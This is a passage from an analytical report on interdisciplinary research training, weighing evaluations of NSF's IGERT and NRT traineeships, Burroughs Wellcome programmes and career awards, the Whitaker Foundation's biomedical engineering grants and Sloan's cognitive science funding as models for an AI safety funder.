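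In the invented example, the psychologist who added machine learning to their existing reading had a pivot size of 0.40, and the one who dropped everything had a pivot size of 1. If the penalty within one person's work applies, the complete break lowers the chance of a hit by about 2.5 points more than the partial one. A student can avoid the admissions penalty by applying for a PhD in their home discipline and studying an AI safety question there. They would need a supervisor willing to take on the topic and someone to teach them machine learning.

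## The IGERT doctoral programme in the United States

In 1998 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began paying universities to add training in other disciplines to ordinary doctorates in science and engineering. Students in its Integrative Graduate Education and Research Traineeship (IGERT) programme still earned their doctorates in a home department. NSF also paid for evaluations that compared IGERT students and graduates with people from ordinary departments.

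### A home department with extra training

NSF gave the money to universities rather than to individual students. Professors from several departments agreed on a shared theme, such as bioinformatics or nanotechnology, and applied for a five-year grant. Hackett and Rhoten (2009), in *The Snowbird Charrette*, put the grants at about $2–3 million each and say that roughly one in ten initial proposals succeeded. By the end of 2009 there were more than 200 projects, which they estimate cost over $500 million in total. Counts of the students vary, but the cost per student was probably between $100,000 and $170,000.

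Students had to meet all the usual requirements of their home department. They also had to complete IGERT's own courses and seminars, laboratory rotations (short periods in different research groups), joint projects or internships, and training in research ethics. They received tuition, a travel and equipment allowance, and a stipend, which was $30,000 a year by the late 2000s.

Many American doctoral students in science support themselves by teaching or by working on a supervisor's grant, and the grant may largely determine what they study. IGERT students received a stipend without these duties. One graduate told the evaluators that the money made it possible to work on a topic new to the adviser's laboratory, which would have been a struggle alongside teaching.

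The programme changed what students learned. Abt Associates, a research company, evaluated it for NSF in 2006 by surveying IGERT departments and the departments they competed with for students. According to Hackett and Rhoten's summary of the results, 64% of IGERT students had worked on research projects with students from other disciplines, compared with 36% of the other students. Half had learned to communicate outside their home discipline, compared with 22% of the others. Professors and students thought that IGERT students knew their own field about as deeply as other students did, but nobody tested their knowledge.

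### The follow-up of IGERT graduates

*Bridging Disciplinary Divides* (Carney and Neishi, 2010) describes a later Abt survey of PhD graduates. Abt approached 869 IGERT graduates, of whom 74% responded, and 827 graduates of similar departments without IGERT, of whom 52% responded. The comparisons between the two groups include only a sample of the IGERT graduates, who had finished between 2001 and 2006. The figures on dissertations, for example, come from 261 IGERT graduates and 436 graduates of the other departments.

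| | IGERT | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to PhD | 5.63 years | 6.04 years |
| Dissertation drew on two or more disciplines | 75% | 61% |
| Dissertation drew on three or more disciplines | 56% | 35% |
| Research is the main part of the job | 75% | 63% |
| Teaching or training is the main part of the job | 17% | 24% |
| Works on projects that require integrating disciplines | 84% | 73% |
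| Collaborates with people outside own discipline | 83% | 81% |

IGERT graduates finished about five months sooner, despite the additional courses. They were also more likely to combine disciplines in their dissertations, although most of the comparison group did so too.

The last two rows are the most relevant to a funder choosing between interdisciplinary training and specialists who collaborate. Graduates of ordinary departments collaborated outside their discipline about as often as IGERT graduates did. If a funder only wants psychologists and computer scientists to work together, these figures give it little reason to pay for a special doctorate. IGERT graduates were more likely to say their projects required them to integrate disciplines, which Carney and Neishi treat as a step beyond collaboration. The survey doesn't show whether those projects produced better research.

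The two groups had similar kinds of jobs. The IGERT graduates were one to eight years past the PhD, and 98% were employed. About 27% had faculty positions, 32% had postdoctoral jobs (mostly at universities), and 22% had permanent or other non-postdoctoral jobs in industry. They reported less difficulty finding a first job than the comparison group did, and 94% thought IGERT had helped them find professional positions.

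Carney and Neishi go too far in concluding that these results dispel concerns about interdisciplinary training and job placement. They compared sectors and job types but did not separate posts at leading research universities from those at other universities. The disadvantage that Zheng and colleagues found in hiring by top universities could therefore exist among IGERT graduates without appearing in these figures. The survey also has no data on the jobs of students who left without a PhD.

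### Selection, money and self-report

IGERT's teaching may not explain the faster degrees and broader dissertations, because the students differed from the comparison group before the teaching began. When they applied to graduate school, 85% of IGERT graduates were keenly interested in interdisciplinary education, compared with 75% of the others. Around 12% of IGERT graduates said they wouldn't have enrolled at their university without the programme. People who arrive wanting to combine disciplines may well do so in any department that lets them.

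IGERT students may have been more capable too, though the evidence conflicts. In the 2006 evaluation, three-quarters of IGERT professors considered their IGERT students better qualified than the department's usual students. Yet the IGERT students had lower average scores on the GRE, the standard American test for admission to graduate school. Projects often interviewed applicants, so they could have selected for motivation or the ability to work with others, which the GRE doesn't measure.

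Money could explain much of the difference in speed. Among IGERT graduates, 86% said financial support had helped them complete their degrees, and 57% said the interdisciplinary theme had. A student who doesn't have to teach has more time to write a dissertation on any topic. To separate the two effects, NSF would have had to give the same unrestricted stipend to some students in ordinary departments and compare them with IGERT students. This experiment would be worthwhile for an AI safety funder because a stipend is much easier to provide than a new curriculum.

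Part of the five-month gap may come from how Carney and Neishi drew their sample. IGERT started in 1998, so a student who joined at the beginning of a PhD and graduated in 2003 can't have taken more than five years, while a comparison graduate that year could have taken eight. Carney and Neishi matched people by graduation year, which doesn't remove this bias. Some trainees must have joined IGERT partway through their PhDs, since few people finish in three years. That would make the bias smaller, but the bias could still account for a good part of the gap.

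The average also leaves out everyone who never finished. About 54% of IGERT students completed a PhD within ten years. Carney and Neishi call this comparable to the 55 to 64% that the Council of Graduate Schools found in a small sample of American universities. IGERT's generous support therefore doesn't seem to have raised the completion rate, though the two sets of figures don't cover the same students and subjects.

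The figures on dissertations have a different weakness, because they rely on graduates' judgments of their own work. Someone who has spent five years in an interdisciplinary programme has learned to describe research as interdisciplinary. A biologist in an ordinary department might use the same statistics and computer models and call all of it biology. Scoring the dissertations' reference lists, for example with the Rao-Stirling index, would have been an independent check.

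Carney and Neishi acknowledge the selection problem and call their findings "exploratory rather than confirmatory". The findings are still mildly encouraging for students, because they show no sign that extra training in other disciplines delayed the degree when the programme also paid for the students' time. Extra courses without that funding might delay it a good deal.

### Papers by IGERT professors

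These surveys came without a comparison of the graduates' publications. Abt commissioned one for the professors who taught in IGERT, which is easy to mistake for evidence about students. *IGERT Initial Impacts Study* (Olivastro, Hamilton and Kroll, 2005) used the CVs of 344 IGERT professors and 249 professors from the comparison departments to count their papers from 1999 to 2003.

The IGERT professors published about 8.5 papers each and the comparison professors about 8.9, which Olivastro and colleagues don't consider an appreciable difference. These figures include only articles, notes and reviews in a citation database. The professors' CVs listed about 12.9 publications per IGERT professor and 12.3 per comparison professor, so which group published slightly more depends on what one counts.

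Papers by IGERT professors received more citations in every discipline except social science. This is probably due more to which professors won the grants than to the grants themselves. NSF rejected about nine in ten initial proposals, and well-known researchers presumably had an advantage. Without citation data from before 1998, we can't tell whether the IGERT professors were already cited more.

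The result also can't show whether interdisciplinary work carries a productivity penalty of the kind Leahey and colleagues measured. IGERT professors published 53.6% of their papers outside their own discipline, compared with 50.5% for the others. The groups differed so little in breadth that one wouldn't expect much difference in output.

### The Snowbird experiment

Hackett and Rhoten wanted to know whether IGERT students did better research, rather than whether they felt prepared to do it. In August 2006 they brought 48 graduate students in environmental science to a lodge in Snowbird, Utah, and gave them two and a half days to design a research project. They called the event a charrette, after a timed design exercise for architecture students.

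The researchers chose 24 IGERT students and 24 students from ordinary disciplinary programmes out of 158 applicants, and formed eight teams of six. Each team contained only IGERT students or only disciplinary students, and was either junior (first or second year of graduate school) or senior (third year or later), with two teams of each type. Every team included life, physical and social scientists, so the disciplinary teams were specialists from different fields working together. The experiment is therefore a rare direct comparison of two things a funder might pay for, training students across disciplines and bringing specialists together in a team.

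Every team had to pose a question about how human activity affects the benefits people get from ecosystems, such as clean water or flood protection, and plan a study of it in two contrasting places. Each team wrote a five-page proposal and gave a 20-minute presentation. Experts, including ecologists, an economist and a mathematician, then independently rated each proposal on 15 criteria from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Hackett and Rhoten combined 13 of the criteria into three scales and reported the other two separately.

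| | Junior, disciplinary | Junior, IGERT | Senior, disciplinary | Senior, IGERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual merit | 3.00 | 3.58 | 3.08 | 2.75 |
| Broader impacts | 3.08 | 3.33 | 2.75 | 2.58 |
| Disciplinary quality | 3.00 | 3.36 | 3.21 | 2.84 |
| Interdisciplinary quality | 3.07 | 3.16 | 3.32 | 2.70 |
| Scientific reasoning | 2.94 | 3.33 | 3.02 | 2.79 |

Hackett and Rhoten had expected IGERT teams to outscore disciplinary teams at both stages, and by a wider margin among senior students, who had more training. The junior IGERT teams scored higher than the junior disciplinary teams on 13 of the 15 criteria, but among senior students the disciplinary teams scored higher on 13. The widest gap was on integration, and integrating disciplines was the main skill IGERT was supposed to teach. The senior disciplinary teams averaged 3.33 on this criterion and the senior IGERT teams averaged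 2.33.

The four types of team had nearly equal average GRE scores, so the ability the test measures doesn't explain the pattern.

#### How much eight teams can show

Hackett and Rhoten tested whether chance could explain the results by counting how often a judge scored an IGERT team above a disciplinary team from the same stage. With ties excluded, the junior IGERT teams won 116 of 163 comparisons, and the senior IGERT teams lost 115 of 154. They calculated the odds of either result arising by chance at below one in a thousand.

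This greatly overstates the evidence, because the comparisons aren't independent. If a team chooses a dull topic or has one overbearing member, every judge may mark it down on most of the criteria. At each stage, the experiment really compares two IGERT teams with two disciplinary teams. If IGERT made no difference, there would still be a one in six chance that both IGERT teams would beat both disciplinary teams, and the same chance that both would lose to them. The session notes also suggest that the senior specialists' result depends heavily on one team, which Hackett and Rhoten describe as among the most successful of the eight.

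The experiment didn't follow anyone over time either. The senior IGERT students had entered earlier versions of the programme and had chosen to stay in it, so they may have differed from the junior students in other ways. All the participants had volunteered for an unusual weekend. Hackett and Rhoten accept the results only provisionally, partly because the sample was small and self-selected and the experiment covered a single subject area.

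The junior teams' scores are also weaker evidence for interdisciplinary training than they first appear. The IGERT teams led by 0.39 points in scientific reasoning and 0.36 in disciplinary quality, but by only 0.09 in interdisciplinary quality, where training in other disciplines should help most. The pattern looks more like what one would expect if IGERT had recruited somewhat better students, who then designed somewhat better studies of any kind.

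#### Learning the rules of collaboration

Notes taken by an observer in each room suggest a possible explanation for the senior IGERT teams' low scores. The three strong teams whose work Hackett and Rhoten describe each found a question that linked a natural system to a human one, then built a model of how the parts affected each other, which showed each member where their knowledge fitted in. One junior IGERT team began with a vague idea of studying water and ended up asking how estuaries recover from damage, a question that needed both its ecologists and its economists.

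The senior IGERT teams spent more effort on the process of collaborating. One planned its whole two and a half days before reading the problem. The teams wanted the question to include every member's discipline, yet members were reluctant to give up their own field's methods or to move far from what they knew. They seemed to be following a script for interdisciplinary teamwork, and they didn't come up with a good question by following it.

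Hackett and Rhoten suspect that the structure of the PhD is partly responsible. IGERT students often began with intense interdisciplinary activity, which faded as they faced qualifying exams, a dissertation and a job market organised by discipline. With so much at stake, students may become cautious. If this is right, a programme that pays for breadth only in the first two years will lose much of the benefit by the time its students do their main research.

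They suggest two remedies. A funder could support interdisciplinary work throughout the PhD and into the first job, or students could learn the concepts and methods of one discipline first and combine them with others later, perhaps alternating between the two. The second remedy fits better with Berkes and colleagues' finding that many specialists in biomedicine broadened after the PhD. Neither remedy has been tested in a trial, and eight teams are too few to show which would work better.

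The observers' notes are still useful to anyone designing a course for AI safety. Lessons on communicating across disciplines may do little for a psychologist and a computer scientist who are not working on a question that requires both their skills. The course would probably do better to give them a real problem early, such as how to tell when human judges wrongly trust an AI system's answer, and let them learn to work together by solving it.

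### From IGERT to the NSF Research Traineeship

NSF later replaced IGERT with the NSF Research Traineeship (NRT), which has supported projects at more than 130 institutions since 2014. NRT still trains students around an interdisciplinary theme, but it has extended eligibility from doctoral students to those on research-based master's degrees. IGERT already aimed to prepare people for work outside universities, but NRT makes preparation for a range of careers its central aim, and NSF asks universities to match their training to employers' needs.

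NRT also collects better data. Since 2021, projects have had to report trainee data through a common system, which NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says will help evaluators identify treatment and comparison groups. Better matching would address some weaknesses of the Abt surveys, but it wouldn't remove differences in motivation. To do that, NSF would have to choose at random among equally suitable applicants.

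NRT's future became uncertain in 2025. Its most recent full call, from August 2024, offered $53 million for about 20 awards, with a deadline every September. NSF's *Innovative traineeships prepare the next generation of STEM leaders* announces $45 million for 15 awards, with AI among the subjects. But the government's 2026 budget request, in NSF's *Summary Tables*, proposed cutting NRT from $58 million to nothing.

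Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to NSF. It gave the agency 124% more than the president had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. It is unclear how much of that went to NRT because the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026) lists the programme without an amount.

In January 2026 NSF said it expected to publish a revised call for new projects that spring. In June the page for the *U.S. National Science Foundation Research Traineeship Program* (NRT) still gave the status as "Waiting for new publication". In September Stone (2026) wrote on behalf of the agency's leadership, in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, that NSF was consolidating its funding opportunities, which could mean that NRT will take a new form or end as a separate programme.

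The 2027 budget request would also affect the mix of subjects. NSF proposes to close its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, which was one of the sponsors of the 2024 call, and to move some of the directorate's grants in behavioural and cognitive science elsewhere in the agency. Universities that wanted to train computer scientists and psychologists together would then have one fewer obvious federal supporter.

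Existing projects can continue in the meantime. In its January notice, NSF planned for yearly reports on about 120 awards. A student who wants this kind of doctorate should therefore ask whether a university's current award still has funded places and how many years of the PhD the money covers.

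## Two foundations that joined physics and engineering to biology

Around the time NSF started IGERT, two private foundations were also trying to bring physicists and engineers into biology. The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, which supports medical research, paid universities to train young scientists and relied on existing departments to hire them. The Whitaker Foundation paid universities to create departments of biomedical engineering, which would need people with mixed training from the start.

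### Ten programmes with two directors each

According to Ionescu-Pioggia and Pion's *Burroughs Wellcome Fund Evaluation Strategy* (2006), the fund had an endowment of $35 million until 1993, when the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, gave it $400 million. Between 1996 and 2000 the Burroughs Wellcome Fund chose ten training programmes, at universities such as Caltech, Princeton and Johns Hopkins, and gave each at least five years of funding. In *Early Career Outcomes*, Sung, Sankaran and two colleagues describe the programmes and what became of the trainees. At least three of the four worked for the fund or had previously worked there.

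Physicists and mathematicians at the time tended to think work on biology lacked rigour, and steered their best students away from it. Biologists often saw physicists as people who could solve technical problems for them. The fund wanted the two sides to choose research questions together, so it required each programme to have one director from biology and one from physics, mathematics, chemistry or engineering.

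The money mainly paid stipends for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. As in IGERT, trainees didn't have to depend on a supervisor's grant. The stipends weren't tied to a department either, so a trainee could join a physics group and a biology group at the same time.

The fund also wanted dual mentoring, in which two researchers from different disciplines supervise one trainee. Trainees with two mentors went to both groups' meetings and got to know the vocabulary, literature and important people in both fields. The programme directors thought dual mentoring was essential and said that shared trainees often brought the two research groups together, but this is only their opinion. Sung and colleagues write in one place that the fund "strongly encouraged" dual mentoring and in another that it was required. If some trainees had only one mentor, comparing them with the others would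 have been an easy way to test its effect, but the report treats all the trainees as one group.

### The alumni in 2007

In 2007 and 2008 the fund asked former trainees for their CVs. The table shows how many people remained at each step.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Doctoral and postdoctoral trainees | 391 |
| Contacted | 367 |
| Responded | 221 |
| Had a PhD by August 2007 | 152 |
| Had a permanent job | 92 |
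| Worked in academia | 75 |
| Had a tenured or tenure-track post | 60 |

Of the 75 academics, 34 were principal investigators or co-investigators on at least one grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research. Most had also continued to mix disciplines. An outside biologist looked at the titles and journals of 345 of their recent papers and classed 71% as interdisciplinary. Sung and colleagues conclude that the trainees were at "no disadvantage" in competing for tenure-track posts and federal grants.

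Sixty percent of the people contacted responded, or 57% of all 391 trainees. The missing trainees probably did worse by this measure, because academics keep their CVs up to date and are easier to find than someone who left for a software company. If the 170 missing trainees were as likely as the others to have a PhD, there would be about 117 more PhD holders. If none of those 117 had a tenure-track post, the share of PhD holders with one would be 60 of 269, or 22%, compared with 39% of the PhD holders who responded.

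Even 22% is comparable to national rates. *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record* reports that 14% of American PhDs in biology, 23% in chemistry and 21% in physics had a tenure-track post five or six years after graduating. The comparison is rough because the fund's trainees ranged from new graduates to people who had finished 16 years earlier. Still, the low response rate alone probably doesn't hide a large disadvantage compared with the average physicist.

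The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem, because these trainees weren't average physicists. Many had won places at some of the country's best universities, whose graduates get a large share of faculty posts anyway. If 50% of specialists from the same laboratories got tenure-track posts, the trainees' 39% would reflect a serious disadvantage that this survey couldn't detect.

Sung and colleagues compare the fund's trainees with people on NIH's National Research Service Awards, which support training in ordinary biomedical research. Four years after the PhD, 59% of the NIH trainees worked in academia, and 69% of those were on the tenure track. The fund's figures, 82% and 80%, are higher but leave out everyone without a permanent job. If the NIH figures cover all trainees, as they seem to, about 41% had a tenure-track post, almost the same as the 39% for the fund's PhD holders. Sung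 and colleagues also mention that 62% of IGERT trainees worked in academia, but that figure isn't comparable either, since many of them were in postdoctoral jobs.

The report has no comparison for grants, so it doesn't show how many similar scientists were co investigators, a role that may involve only a small part of a project. The obstacle trainees named most often was that departments and funders expect an expert in one field and may give little credit for work in the other.

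The figures on postdoctoral training are also hard to interpret. Only 17% of the employed alumni who had finished their PhDs by 2003 had done no postdoctoral training, compared with nearly half of physical science PhDs nationally. Sung and colleagues attribute the difference to a culture that steered people towards academia. But the fund recruited some of its trainees as postdoctoral researchers, so those trainees necessarily had postdoctoral training.

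The programmes also seem to have changed the universities. Five of the ten added new interdisciplinary courses to a core curriculum, five reported hiring interdisciplinary faculty, and six won further money for a new programme, centre or building. The programme directors supplied this information and had reason to present it favourably, but new courses and hires are easier to verify than a change of culture.

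### From training programmes to career awards

The fund changed its approach before it had any of these results. In 1999 it launched an award for individual scientists, and after 2000 it chose no new training programmes. Sung and colleagues explain that the programmes had served to get such training started, and that the fund saw support for promising individuals as its main strength. The change therefore isn't evidence that the training had failed.

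The Burroughs Wellcome Fund's award helps postdoctoral researchers move into faculty posts. It is worth $560,000 over five years, according to *Career Awards at the Scientific Interface (CASI)* (2026). Recipients get $100,000 a year for one or two years of postdoctoral work, then the rest once they are in a faculty job, normally $120,000 a year for three years. Applicants usually need a PhD in mathematics, computing, engineering or a physical science, and one to five years of postdoctoral research. The selection committee looks for deep training in a discipline other than biology, and recipients can use some of the money for advanced biology courses. The fund particularly encourages proposals that use machine learning. It made ten awards in 2025.

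Applicants don't need a job offer, and anyone who has already accepted a tenure-track post is ineligible. A biology department may hesitate to hire a physicist who has never won a grant for biological research. The award makes hiring the physicist less risky, because it comes with at least $360,000. But only $24,000 a year of this can go towards salary and benefits, so the university still needs to have a vacancy and pay for the post.

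The best evidence on these awards is much stronger than the evidence on the ten training programmes. Ionescu-Pioggia and Pion describe a similar award that the fund gave to biomedical researchers. Of 126 recipients who started between 1995 and 1999, 97.6% had tenure-track university posts by 2003. But only 10.7% of applicants won the award, so the recipients might have done well without it. The fund therefore commissioned a comparison of all 781 people who applied from 1996 to 1999, including those who were interviewed but did not win. That study and the earlier survey of recipients together cost $90,000, less than 0.1% of what the fund spent on the awards, so few funders could plausibly say that following up rejected applicants is too expensive.

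In *Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of BWF Interdisciplinary Postdoctoral to Faculty Transition*, Sekhon, Scott and colleagues used the same design to study the interface awards. Recipients later won federal grants at a higher rate, and received more grant money overall, than applicants who were rejected after an interview, applicants who were never interviewed, and a random sample of people with a comparable NIH award. The rejected interviewees are the most useful comparison, but the committee was trying to pick the best interviewees, so the winners would probably have been somewhat ahead even without the money.

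The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust, which supported biomedical research in general, made a similar award. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Markey Scholars Program* (2006) found that scholars who became academics got tenure after an average of 5.4 years, compared with 7.1 and 7.8 years in two groups of other candidates. Again, the difference may reflect how the scholars were selected.

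None of these comparisons tests interdisciplinary training, because all applicants for an interface award, whether they win or lose, have already moved from physics or computing into biology. The results suggest that money and prestige help such people when they look for a permanent post. The survey of alumni can't show whether a doctoral programme would have helped them get that far.

### How Whitaker spent its endowment

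Biomedical engineers once had trouble getting funding. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Biomedical Engineering Willed into Existence*, NIH regularly rejected proposals that involved a lot of engineering, which it thought belonged at NSF, while NSF thought that engineering proposals with a lot of medicine belonged at NIH. Uncas Whitaker, an engineer who had built a large electrical connector company, died in 1975. He and his wife left $131 million to a foundation, which settled on biomedical engineering as its main cause.

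In 1991 Whitaker's governing committee decided to spend all of the foundation's assets and close in 2006, as Bloom (2005) reports in *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell*. Most foundations spend about 5% of their assets a year and are meant to last forever. Whitaker's annual spending rose from $14 million to between $60 million and $70 million, according to The Scientist's *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation’s Demise* (2006) puts total spending at $825 million, far more than the original bequest, partly because the foundation's investments did well in the 1990s. More than $700 million went to biomedical engineering.

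*BME 2.0* (Miller, Brightman and colleagues, 2023) lists the foundation's research grants to 1,500 junior faculty, 400 graduate fellowships and 110 awards of $1 million for hiring professors. The foundation also paid for new curricula, internships at 33 universities and 13 buildings.

For its largest awards, the foundation required a university to put the new department in its engineering school and develop a full undergraduate curriculum. It also expected universities to match or nearly match its money, so that they would have a stake in the department after 2006.

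In 2001, for example, the foundation gave Boston University $14 million and the university added $18 million, according to the university's *A milestone for biomedical engineering*. The money paid for part of a new building and for 12 new professors, who had secondary appointments in eight other departments, including physics and ophthalmology. The university's newspaper, B.U. Bridge (2003), reported that the grant also supported first-year graduate fellowships and a core curriculum in biology, physiology and computation.

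The undergraduate curriculum may have mattered as much as the buildings. At Washington University in St. Louis, a six-year-old department had 10 full-time professors, more than 270 undergraduates and nearly 70 graduate students, according to the university's *Uncas A. Whitaker Hall dedicated* (2002). Undergraduates bring in tuition fees and need teachers every year, so a university has much more reason to keep the professors when a grant runs out than it would if the programme trained only doctoral students.

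The United States had 22 biomedical engineering departments in the early 1990s and about 80 after the foundation closed, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable.

### Where biomedical engineers found work

The foundation's grantees did well. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, Whitaker launched the careers of 1,500 researchers, who account for more than 200 significant products, over 100 companies and 278 patents. The Roundtable doesn't compare them with other engineers, and they already had faculty posts. Students in the new departments had less certain prospects.

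Some researchers warned at the time that Whitaker was helping to train more biomedical engineers than the field could employ. The foundation's staff pointed to a government forecast that jobs in the field would grow by 31% through 2012, about twice as fast as jobs in general. But the field was small, so even rapid growth would add few jobs. IEEE EMBS, an international society of biomedical engineers, reports that from 2002 to 2011 the number of students majoring in the subject rose by more than 300% and the number of PhDs by more than 400%, much faster than the number of jobs. In 2018 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 19,800 biomedical engineering jobs nationwide and expected about 700 more over the next ten years.

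Many graduates do something else. Duke Biomedical Engineering's *Undergraduate Student Outcomes* reports that 65% of its graduates from 2022 to 2025 were working six months later and 29% were continuing their education. Recent employers included Google as well as Medtronic, which makes medical devices, and some graduates went on to medical or law school. Duke has one of the oldest programmes in the field, so these figures may be better than average, and they don't show how many graduates use their training. But they suggest that graduates can find work even when few jobs have "biomedical engineer" in the title.

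Employers may still prefer someone with a conventional degree. IEEE EMBS describes students who feel they have learned a little about many things and mastered none. In 2023, Miller and colleagues were still answering the question of why a company should hire a biomedical engineer instead of a chemical, electrical or mechanical one. They answered that biomedical engineers understand both biology and mathematical models. That would be a good reason in a job that needs both, but a company designing pacemaker circuits might reasonably choose the electrical engineer.

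A study of inventors at 3M suggests that breadth is worth most when it is added to depth. According to the National Research Council's *Convergence* (2014), inventors with deep expertise had more patents and citations, while those with both depth and breadth were better at turning inventions into products. The inventors who were good at combining technologies had mastered a core subject and extended their knowledge over time. The fund's career awards suit such people better than a broad first degree does.

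### The foundation's share of the credit

Shu Chien, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that without Whitaker the field would have taken 20 more years to get where it was in 2006. He knew the field well but was hardly neutral, because he had led one of the first two departments to win the foundation's leadership awards.

The number of departments gives a rougher but less personal estimate. The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits the foundation with spurring the development of 30 departments, while Purdue University's *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation* (2003) credits the foundation's awards with enabling 38 universities to establish one. If the total rose by 58, between 20 and 28 universities created departments without such an award. Peter Katona, the foundation's last president, thought Whitaker's grants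 had encouraged other universities to follow. Alternatively, universities may have been ready to create these departments anyway, in which case some of the 30 or 38 would have appeared without Whitaker too.

A few had done so earlier. *The development of biomedical engineering as experienced by one biomedical engineer* describes a centre at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute that existed by 1974 and became a department over roughly the next decade. At least one of its researchers had NIH money, so the division between NIH and NSF was never complete.

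The matching rule makes the foundation's effect harder to judge. A university that puts $18 million into biomedical engineering obviously wants it, and might have built a smaller program, or built one later, without the foundation. One could compare the universities that won awards with those that narrowly lost, as Sekhon and colleagues did for individuals. But Katona said that in the boom years the foundation could fund almost every proposal that its reviewers rated highly, so there may be few strong unsuccessful applicants to study.

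Demand from industry doesn't seem to explain how the field began. *Regulation and Certification of (Bio)Medical Engineers* argues that American universities developed it without any specific demand from employers, who already had other kinds of engineers to do the work. Student demand better explains the field's later growth. When the University of California, Davis, opened its department with $12 million from Whitaker, it reported that as many as 20% of new engineering students would choose the specialty.

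Federal money probably matters more to the field's survival than to its start. Congress created an NIH institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering only in December 2000, when the growth in departments was well under way. By 2006 the institute was giving out $270 million a year, about four times as much as Whitaker had at its peak. Miller and colleagues think Whitaker's influence on the field probably led to the institute, so the foundation would deserve some credit for the federal money. *Biomedical Engineering Professional Skills Development* says only that the foundations' spending coincided with a rise in federal investment.

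Individual researchers give more direct evidence that Whitaker filled a gap. Bloom quotes Darrell Irvine, who won one of Whitaker's last research grants in 2003. Irvine thought NIH was extremely unlikely to have funded the same work, because he had a short track record and too little data. Those problems would hurt a young researcher in any field. Whitaker was therefore useful partly because it took risks on new researchers, as well as accepting interdisciplinary proposals.

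Many departments probably opened sooner, and with more professors, than they would have without the foundation. Nobody has measured how much sooner, so 20 years is a guess. The foundation also had a large influence on their becoming engineering departments with undergraduates.

When the foundation closed, the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* reported fears that researchers would be left without support. But the departments survived, and by 2018 the country had 118 undergraduate programmes in the subject. Miller and colleagues still counted well over a hundred in 2023. These counts are better evidence of lasting change than the foundation's own reports, because by then universities had been paying for the posts without its help for more than a decade.

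### Training people or creating posts

A new department changes who decides on a researcher's career, which training the researcher cannot do. *Convergence* points out that many researchers who combine disciplines still have to get tenure through one main department. Most of the Burroughs Wellcome alumni with NIH grants worked in departments such as statistics, physics and mathematics, where their colleagues might not have known how to judge a paper on cell biology. In a biomedical engineering department, colleagues could judge all of a researcher's work and would expect it to combine disciplines.

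A department with permanent professors and a steady supply of undergraduates can also train new people indefinitely. The ten Burroughs Wellcome programmes trained 391 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in about a decade, but after that each programme's future depended on whether its university found more money. The disadvantage of a department is that it may keep training people even if no one wants to hire them.

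Whitaker spent $700 million on biomedical engineering, which would pay for 1,250 interface career awards at today's rate, ignoring inflation, so few funders could copy it. UK AISI's £27 million alignment fund is roughly what Boston University and the foundation spent on one department in 2001.

Whitaker also had 15 years to spend its money, and medicine was certain to need engineers at the end of them. An AI safety funder can't be nearly as sure which combination of subjects the field will need in 2041. A department founded for today's questions could by then be training people for problems that no longer exist, whereas a five-year award commits a funder to one person and one project.

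An AI safety funder could instead pay for individual posts in existing departments, as Whitaker's 110 hiring awards did on a larger scale. For example, it could pay the first few years' salary of a professor who studies how people judge AI systems, with a main appointment in psychology and a secondary one in computer science. The university would have to agree at the start to take over the salary, and before the tenure review both departments would have to agree on what counts as good work. This would create a vacancy, which a career award can't do, and give the professor a home discipline to fall back on. But psychologists would still have the most say over tenure, so it would work best in a department that already wanted such a person.

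## Cognitive science, behavioural economics and computational social science

A funder can pay for research, meetings and short schools and leave the hiring to existing departments, rather than create new departments as the Whitaker Foundation did. Foundations did this in cognitive science and behavioural economics, and two researchers, Matt Salganik and Chris Bail, built a network of summer schools in computational social science. All three fields combine the study of people with something more formal or technical, so they are closer than biomedical engineering to AI safety's mixture of social science and machine learning.

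### Sloan's programme in cognitive science

Cognitive science began with the idea that thinking is a form of computation, which gave psychologists and computer scientists some questions in common. In *The cognitive revolution*, the psychologist George Miller dates the field to the 1950s. Psychologists were then moving away from behaviourism, which had kept mental states out of respectable research, and people in several disciplines were finding that they couldn't solve some of their problems without help from the others. *Cognitive science* reports that many commentators give an exact date, 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at MIT. From 1960 to 1972, Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies hosted scholars of several disciplines, as Cohen-Cole (2007) describes in *Instituting the science of mind*.

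In the late 1970s the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, started a programme to unite psychology, linguistics, computer science, anthropology, neuroscience and philosophy. In 1978 a committee reported to the foundation's advisers on the state of the art. Sloan provided what *Cognitive science* calls a "substantial infusion of funds", while the field was also acquiring research centres, conferences and journals.

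The field was therefore about 20 years old when Sloan began funding it, so Sloan didn't start it. The money may have made the field larger or brought people together sooner, but its effect is hard to judge because there is no similar field without Sloan funding to compare it with.

### Whether the six disciplines united

Some forty years later, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, used four indicators to look for signs that the disciplines had formed a single science. Two came from the Cognitive Science Society's first journal: the authors' departments for 1,020 articles published since 2000, and the journal's citation links with other journals in 2000, 2007 and 2014. The other two were the subjects in which cognitive science professors had earned their doctorates and the courses that North American universities required of undergraduates.

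Núñez and colleagues found that psychology had largely taken over the journal *Cognitive Science*, and that universities didn't agree on what cognitive science students should learn. Anthropology had almost disappeared from the field, with no professors trained in it and no compulsory courses. They concluded that cognitive science had remained multidisciplinary, with several disciplines working side by side, and had never developed the shared theories of an interdisciplinary field.

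The teaching results are more convincing than the journal data, because Núñez and colleagues, like Petersen and colleagues, classed authors by department. A psychologist who builds computer models of memory is doing just what Sloan hoped for, but is counted only as a psychologist. The journal data therefore can't show whether psychology pushed the other disciplines out or absorbed some of their methods.

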